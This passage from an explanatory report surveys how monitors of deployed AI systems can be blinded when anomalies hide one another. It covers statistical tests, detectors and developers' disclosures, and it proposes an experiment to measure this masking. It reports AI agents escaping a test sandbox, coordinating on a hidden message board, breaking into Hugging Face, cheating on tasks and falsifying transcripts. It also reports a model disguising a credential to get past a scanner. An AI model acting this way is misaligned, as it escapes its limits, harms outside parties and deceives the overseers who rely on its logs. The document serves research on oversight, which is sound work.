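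Fisher's method also assumes independent p-values. Bates and colleagues showed that p-values computed from the same reference set are dependent, even if the outputs are independent, and that this can greatly increase false alarms. The p-values of any two normal outputs have a correlation of only 1/(n + 2), where n is the number of reference outputs, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of outputs tested. With three times as many tested outputs as references, the combined statistic has four times the variance it would have if the p-values were independent. The false-alarm rate is then about 20.5 percent instead of 5 percent, and for the worst tenth of reference sets it is at least 71.7 percent.

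They derived a correction. Let γ be the number of outputs divided by the number of references, m the number of outputs and F Fisher's statistic. The corrected statistic is

[F + 2(√(1 + γ) − 1)m] / √(1 + γ),

which the monitor compares with the usual chi-squared threshold. For small groups the correction hardly matters. If a monitor combines 25 outputs and has 2,500 references, the uncorrected false-alarm rate is about 5.1 percent. But the correction only deals with dependence that comes from the shared references. It does nothing about outputs that resemble one another because the same person prompted them.

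### Tests that accumulate evidence over time

A monitor that repeats a batch test every day will eventually raise a false alarm, even at a strict threshold. Sequential tests limit the chance of a false alarm ever occurring. One kind, the conformal test martingale, treats monitoring as a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed.

The bettor starts with one unit of money and bets on each p-value before seeing it. A bet on small p-values multiplies the money by 1.5 − p, so a p-value of 0.01 increases it by 49 percent and a p-value of 0.9 reduces it by 40 percent. If nothing has changed, p-values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the average multiplier is 1 and the money does not grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches c units is then at most 1/c, so a monitor that sounds an alarm at 100 units has at most a 1 percent chance of ever raising a false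 alarm.

Faint anomalies can add up quickly under this rule. If a fault shifts every output by one standard deviation, a bettor who always bets on small p-values typically reaches 100 units after about 22 outputs. But in normal traffic, this strategy typically loses more than 4 percent of the money on each output, because a percentage loss outweighs an equal percentage gain when they compound. The money grows only if at least about 18 percent of outputs have the fault. Better strategies adjust their bets as they learn from earlier p-values, or stop betting for a while. Even so, a sequential test of this kind is better suited to detecting a lasting change than a few anomalies among many normal outputs.

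Masking can also return in versions that add each new output to the reference set after scoring it. A strong fault would trigger the alarm long before its outputs changed the reference set much, but a faint one might not.

A test that detects any change will also raise alarms for ordinary, harmless changes in traffic. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by giving the references different weights. If Spanish requests rise from 10 to 30 percent of traffic, for example, each Spanish reference should count three times as much and each of the others about 0.78 times as much. The p-value is then the total weight of the references that score higher than the new output, with a random rule for ties. The shift towards Spanish no longer counts as evidence of a fault, but a change in how the model answers Spanish requests still does.

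WATCH runs a second test on the inputs alone. If this test detects a change, WATCH starts to adapt its weights. If the main test then raises an alarm, this suggests that the new inputs are too different from the references for the weights to correct. If only the main test raises an alarm, the relationship between inputs and correct answers has probably changed. Prinster and colleagues give the example of a tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. More young patients would be a mild change. The tool would need retraining if many patients were older than any in the training data, or if a new infection appeared that was especially severe in children.

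This design needs the correct answer for each case. A hospital eventually learns which patients developed sepsis, but the operator of a language model would have to check its outputs or get labels some other way. The guarantee also depends on how the weights are calculated. Prinster and colleagues corrected their theory after finding that earlier versions of the paper omitted a key assumption, though they report that the correction does not affect their experiments.

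### An experiment with "quirky" language models

Johnston and colleagues compared detectors with and without access to the test batch, using two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and questions about subjects such as arithmetic, city populations and the sentiment of a text. The models were meant to give the correct answer for 16 "Alice-like" names and follow the faulty rule for 16 "Bob-like" names. Using many names made it harder for a detector to succeed by recognising a particular one.

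The trusted examples came from the easiest quarter of the questions and used four of the Alice-like names. The test examples came from the hardest quarter and used 12 other names of each kind. Johnston and colleagues call a detector "online" if it learned only from the trusted examples and "offline" if it also used the test batch. One offline detector used a version of quantum entropy scoring. The table shows each detector's average AUROC (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

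| Detector | Uses the batch | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy score on activations | Yes | 0.936 | 0.791 |
| Likelihood ratio on activations | Yes | 0.828 | Not reported |
| Mixture of two normal distributions | Yes | 0.778 | Not reported |
| Local outlier factor on activations | No | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Mahalanobis distance on activations | No | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Local outlier factor on probe effects | No | 0.852 | 0.737 |

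The probe effects in the last row are estimates of how far a probe's accuracy would fall if the model's internals were changed. A probe is a small classifier that predicts the model's answer from its activations. On both models, the entropy score did better than every online detector. But on Mistral, the other two offline detectors did worse than the best online ones, so access to the batch was not enough by itself to outperform online detection.

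The entropy score also detected the faulty rule on questions where that rule happened to give the correct answer, so it was detecting more than wrong answers. On Mistral, its AUROC was 0.926 for those questions and 0.964 for questions where the two rules gave different answers.

Most of the improvement came from a few kinds of question. The next table compares the entropy score with the local outlier factor, both applied to activations.

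| Questions | Mistral, online | Mistral, entropy | Llama, online | Llama, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (average) | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.967 | 1.000 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.846 | 1.000 | 0.583 | 0.622 |
| City populations | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.581 | 0.538 |
| Sentiment | 0.658 | 0.975 | 0.488 | 0.789 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.513 | 0.814 | 0.558 | 0.571 |
| Science | 0.619 | 0.637 | 0.572 | 0.386 |

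The online detector was already almost perfect on arithmetic. On Llama, the entropy score clearly helped with sentiment but did worse on populations and science. The science questions were a severe test because the correct answer was "true" for over 99 percent of the easy ones and "false" for over 99 percent of the hard ones.

The averages also include models that had not properly learned the faulty rule, although Johnston and colleagues say they excluded these cases. Llama, for example, did not learn it for the science and hemisphere questions. Without those two sets of questions, Llama's average is about 0.86 for the entropy score and 0.81 for the local outlier factor, a somewhat wider gap than in the published averages.

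This experiment does not isolate the benefit of testing outputs jointly, partly because the detectors use different scoring rules. An offline detector can also learn from the batch how hard questions differ from the easy, trusted ones, which could help or mislead it whether or not there are several anomalies. A direct test would keep the detector and the normal outputs the same and change only the number of anomalies in the batch. The size of the advantage is also uncertain, because an earlier write-up of the Mistral experiment by EleutherAI, the research group that ran it, gives the same 0.936 for the entropy score but 0.871 for Mahalanobis distance instead of 0.816.

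The conditions also favoured joint detection because all the anomalies came from one faulty rule. EleutherAI points out that having many examples should help if the anomalies come from a small number of processes. If each anomaly had a different cause, examples of some would reveal little about the rest.

The anomalies were also common in the test data, but may be very rare in real traffic. Suppose a fault shifts activations by three standard deviations in one direction. This more than triples the variance in that direction if the fault affects half of the outputs, but adds only 0.9 percent if it affects one in a thousand. With a million outputs and 4,096 activations for each, random variation alone would make some direction vary about 13 percent more than expected, even if the monitor had an exact model of how normal outputs vary. The 0.9 percent increase would therefore be too small for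 an entropy score to give the fault's direction extra weight.

Joint tests also can't work until enough anomalies have arrived. Johnston and colleagues compare the offline setting to one in which an operator can collect examples of bad behaviour and gradually reduce how often it happens. If a single output could cause serious harm, the monitor would have to recognise the first one without evidence from any others.

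## What is known about masking in the monitoring of deployed AI systems?

A direct test of masking would show a monitor the same anomaly twice, once alone and once among other anomalies, and compare the verdicts. No such test on the outputs of a deployed language model or agent system appears to have been published, though a developer may have run one privately. The evidence is therefore indirect and comes from developers' descriptions of their monitors, reports on one large incident, and experiments designed for other purposes.

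### What developers disclose

AI companies use agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as a command line, for their own programming and research. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from a research organisation that studies AI governance, describes how companies check these agents. A separate AI model reads transcripts of the agents' actions and flags suspicious activity. Human reviewers then decide whether it is a real concern. The monitoring is "offline" because it takes place after the agent has acted. (Johnston and colleagues used the same word for detectors that learn from the test batch.)

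*Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, assessed risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. As far as GovAI knows, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published information about their offline monitoring. Both test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are artificial transcripts containing the kind of harmful action a misaligned model might take.

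Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these attacks, but not how many of the flagged transcripts later filters pass on to reviewers. The share of attacks caught could be much lower than the share flagged. If a monitor flagged 90 percent of attacks, the filters passed on 60 percent of those and reviewers recognised 80 percent of the attacks they read, the company would catch only 43 percent of attacks. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees had flagged independently. GovAI points out that this is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour.

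GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of outputs they monitor in each type of deployment, the share of synthetic attacks that reach reviewers, the share that reviewers escalate, and the delay before detection. It also recommends making the attacks realistic. These figures would measure a monitor's overall performance, but they would reveal masking only if companies also varied the number of attacks present at once. A company that plants one attack at a time learns only how often its monitoring detects lone attacks. The detection rate could be much lower during a wave of similar attacks if reviewers had to divide their time among them.

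OpenAI has disclosed the most about what its monitors receive. According to IT Brief UK, a trade publication, the monitor for OpenAI's internal coding agents normally receives the full conversation, including the model's written reasoning, its tool calls and their results. Less than 0.1 percent of traffic is unmonitored, mainly in custom or local setups. This traffic is not a random sample, so anomalies could be more common in it.

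OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains why the company began to monitor whole sessions of a model that can work for days. In one case, after a scanner blocked the model from using a login credential, the model split the credential into two parts and disguised them so that the scanner would not recognise it. Each step could look acceptable, but the sequence was a deliberate attempt to get around a safeguard. This is a collective anomaly rather than masking, because the steps would have looked acceptable even if the monitor had seen each one alone.

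After pausing access to the model, OpenAI built a monitor that reads the whole session as it develops and can stop it and alert the user. To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. But OpenAI gives no detection rates, and the model may not have misbehaved the same way each time.

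The post describes a monitor that looks for signs that the model is bypassing a user's instruction or a safety boundary. This does not require a baseline of normal sessions, though the post does not specify whether the monitor uses one or what share of sessions it covers. If such a monitor reads each session separately, with fixed instructions and a fixed threshold, anomalies in one session cannot mask those in another.

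OpenAI has continued to tune its monitoring system to reduce unnecessary interruptions. This could cause masking if many similar anomalies set off so many alerts that engineers mistook them for false alarms and made the system less sensitive. OpenAI does not describe the data behind its changes, so outsiders cannot judge how likely this is.

### A monitor with a fixed threshold

In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor whose design prevents masking between outputs. It checks each output while the model is still producing it. After each step, which can be a fragment of a word, a line of reasoning or a reply in a conversation, another model estimates the probability that the output is safe. The monitor raises an alarm the first time this estimate falls below a threshold.

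To choose λ, the designer needs a separate set of outputs that people or software have labelled safe or unsafe. These should come from the same distribution as the outputs that the monitor will judge. For a target false-alarm rate α, the designer picks the largest λ for which

[n / (n + 1)] × R(λ) + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where n is the number of safe outputs in the set and R(λ) is the share of them that the monitor would wrongly flag. With 99 safe outputs and a target of 5 percent, the monitor may flag at most four of them. This is the same calculation as for a conformal p-value, applied to the lowest safety estimate that each output receives. It keeps the false-alarm rate within the target on average over possible calibration sets. Schirmer and colleagues also tested a stricter version that keeps within the target for all but a chosen share of those sets.

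They compared both versions with a more complex method, the e-valuator, which builds up evidence from the sequence of safety estimates. One test used two models' step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90 percent of the problems and Mistral 7B solved 26 percent. The fixed-threshold monitors typically flagged wrong solutions about halfway through. The e-valuators tended to raise alarms later, and one version exceeded its false-alarm target on Mistral at the 5 and 10 percent settings.

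The quality of the safety estimates affected power more than the choice of method. On FineHarm, a set of harmful and harmless replies, power was close to 100 percent with estimates from a model trained on similar data. On conversations in which people had tried to provoke harmful replies, power stayed below 80 percent with estimates from a general safety classifier. In the mathematics test with Mistral, a specialised checker gave the monitors a power above 90 percent at a false-alarm rate of about 30 percent. Power fell to about 50 percent when the monitors used Mistral's own confidence in its words instead. A false-alarm rate of 30 percent would be far too high for a monitor with heavy traffic.

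In this design, one output cannot affect the verdict on another, because the threshold is fixed and each estimate depends only on the prompt and the output so far. An early step can change the estimate for a later step of the same output, but it cannot cancel an alarm already raised. Masking could still occur if unsafe outputs were labelled as safe, because they would contaminate the calibration set.

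### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that require exploiting security flaws. Agents in the test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit laboratory, investigated. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

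These anomalies had common causes. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test (22 percent), yet these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, found one another's messages and recruited others.

So many related anomalies might seem a likely case of masking, but OpenAI's monitors did raise alarms:

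| Date | What the monitors detected | What staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A scan of the internal research network | Traced it to agents in an ExploitGym test that were using a message board, but advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | A failure of the software service that hosted the board, after heavy use by agents | Found that agents had gained administrator access, and took the service offline. Tests resumed on 7 July |
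| 19 July | Unusual requests involving accounts and permissions | Stopped the tests, and found evidence of a link to Hugging Face the next day |

Agents had set up a new message board by 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. The alert that led OpenAI to discover its agents' role came about a week after the break-in began and three days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. In late May, an internal team had seen an agent using a message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the technical report that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

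Neither investigation attributes a missed or late alarm to the number of anomalies. OpenAI says its monitoring of models' reasoning had focused on internal coding, not on research work such as these tests. The tests also ran without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products. The alert of 27 June led staff to the message board, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not see its significance, even after the alert of 5 July. The large number of agents helped expose the problem in early July, because their heavy use of the service caused the failure that set off the second alert.

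OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible because the agents often wrote openly about cheating, but OpenAI made the claim after studying the incident and improving its ability to recognise this behaviour. Wijk and colleagues did not check the claim because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of safeguards. For the same reason, they can't rule out that masking played some part.

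The incident shows that the contamination rate depends on which part of a system is monitored. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 attackers were at most a few percent of them. But at the height of the attack, more than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board quickly joined in. The part of the software service that held the board contained about 20 million files and folders, most of which seemed to be related to cheating. A detector trained on that part of the service to recognize normal behavior would have classified cheating as normal.

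There is no evidence that OpenAI used such a detector, but the risk is relevant to its plans, which include alarms for unusual volumes of network traffic and sensors for abnormal activity on its computers. Such alarms often depend on a baseline of ordinary activity. Agents had been leaving messages in the service since 12 May, so a baseline learned in June would have included their traffic.

Agents also tried to hide their actions by altering the records. Some developed a way to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run, and shared it on the board. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. All the cases they found were small tests, and the steps needed to set up the deception remained visible. OpenAI's account differs somewhat. It reports that no attempt it observed had affected the logs its monitors ultimately see.

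If this technique had hidden part of the attack, one agent's misbehaviour would have made another's harder to detect. But it would have done so by falsifying the evidence rather than distorting the monitor's standard, so a clean trusted set or a robust estimate would not have helped.

### Monitors that read several outputs

Some monitors evaluate several outputs together, which might help when agents cooperate. *LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi et al., 2025) presents a detector for systems in which several language-model agents work on one task. In such a system, one agent's error can spread to the others, so a monitor that checks each agent separately may miss the overall failure.

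LumiMAS records every agent's activity during a run in a single log. It analyzes the log with autoencoders, neural networks that compress data and then reconstruct it. An autoencoder trained on normal logs should reconstruct similar logs well and unusual ones badly, so a large reconstruction error suggests an anomaly. One autoencoder processes measurements such as how long each agent ran, how many tools it used and how much text it handled. Another processes numerical representations of what the agents wrote. A third combines the compressed versions of both.

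Solomon and colleagues tested the system on seven applications built on two software platforms. The failures included false statements, bias and malicious instructions hidden in the agents' sources. They report that the system was effective, but they did not set out to measure masking.

Several faulty agents in one run could make the run easier to detect, as with pooling by account. The risk of masking comes from training, because an autoencoder could learn to reconstruct a failure that occurred often in its training logs.

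LumiMAS also passes suspicious logs to a language model that classifies the failure. This model can label a log as harmless, which reduces false alarms but may discard real anomalies. A test of masking would therefore need to count anomalies before and after this step.

A monitor can also compare several answers to the same prompt. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a harmful request once and comply the next time. Luo and Gowda (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, used four small models to generate one to five answers per prompt. They counted a prompt as getting past the model's safeguards if any of its answers looked harmful.

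The measured success rate rose with the number of answers per prompt, and most of the increase came by about the third answer. This suggests that some prompts produce harmful answers more reliably than others. If every answer had an independent 10 percent chance of being harmful, the success rate would climb almost steadily, from 10 percent with one answer to 27 percent with three and 41 percent with five.

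False alarms may account for part of the increase. Luo and Gowda used simple automatic rules to decide which answers were harmful, and they acknowledge that these rules are imperfect. If the rules wrongly flagged 2 percent of safe answers, they would flag at least one of five answers for about 10 percent of safe prompts.

Additional harmful answers cannot cause masking under this rule, because one is enough to flag the prompt. Luo and Gowda also tested a detector that looks for inconsistencies between answers, and masking could affect it. Suppose a detector counted only the pairs of answers in which one complied and the other refused. With five answers, there would be four such pairs if one answer complied and six if two or three did. If all five complied, there would be none, and the harmful answers would mask one another completely. Luo and Gowda's detector compares meanings in a more complex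 way, so this example shows only a possible weakness, not a measured one.

A detector based on word frequencies reached an AUROC of 0.95 when it was trained on one Qwen model's answers and tested on another's. The same kind of detector, trained on the smaller Qwen model and tested on Google's Gemma, scored 0.52, barely better than chance. A test of masking on one model may therefore not predict how the same monitor behaves on another.

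### An experiment that would measure masking

A developer could measure masking on recorded traffic without risk to users. The experiment needs a large set of outputs that people have checked and found normal, and two groups of planted anomalies, called targets and companions. The experimenter measures how well the detector finds the targets, which the companions might hide. The detector, its settings and its method of choosing a threshold stay the same throughout.

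The experimenter first tests each target among normal outputs only, then repeats the test with 10, 100 and 1,000 companions in a batch of 20,000. The companions replace normal outputs, so the batch size does not change. Each test must include only one target, because targets could mask one another.

Similarity matters as well as number. The companions could be near-copies of the target, different outputs from the same fault, or outputs from unrelated faults. Near-copies are the hardest case for a detector that compares neighbours, while unrelated anomalies could be enough to raise a percentile threshold. The experimenter can put the companions in the reference set, in the test batch or in both:

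| Reference set | Companions in the test batch | What the condition measures |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | No | Detection of a lone anomaly |
| Clean | Yes | Masking through the batch, for example when anomalies compete for a limited number of reviews |
| Contaminated | No | Masking through the reference set |
| Contaminated | Yes | The combined effect |

The test measures net loss, which is the number of targets that the monitor flags when they appear alone but misses when they appear with companions, minus the number that it flags only with companions. If companions mask 44 of 200 targets and reveal four others, the net loss is 40 targets, or 20 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 14 to 26 points, assuming the targets are independent. Measuring smaller effects takes many more targets. If 3 percent were masked and 1 percent revealed, measuring the net loss of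 two points to within about one point would take roughly 1,600 targets. The experimenter should also repeat the test with new companions and reference sets, since one unusual selection could affect the results for every target.

The experimenter should then adjust the detector's threshold on a separate set of normal outputs to restore the intended false-alarm rate, and count the detected targets again. If the count is still lower than it was without the companions, they have changed how the detector ranks outputs as well as its threshold.

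A monitor with a fixed threshold and clean calibration data, like the one Schirmer and colleagues tested, would be a useful control. Its verdicts should not depend on the companions, so any consistent difference would point to an error in the experiment. Monitors based on language models may give different verdicts on the same transcript when run twice. Repeating the test without companions would show how often this happens.

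Developers already have much of the material for this test. They could use their synthetic attacks as targets and companions, or models trained to follow a faulty rule, as in the experiment by Johnston and colleagues. OpenAI also has the transcripts from the Hugging Face incident, which contain real anomalies with common causes. The test should include the filters and the reviewers' usual daily limit, because reviewers could leave most of the targets unread even if the monitor flagged them all.
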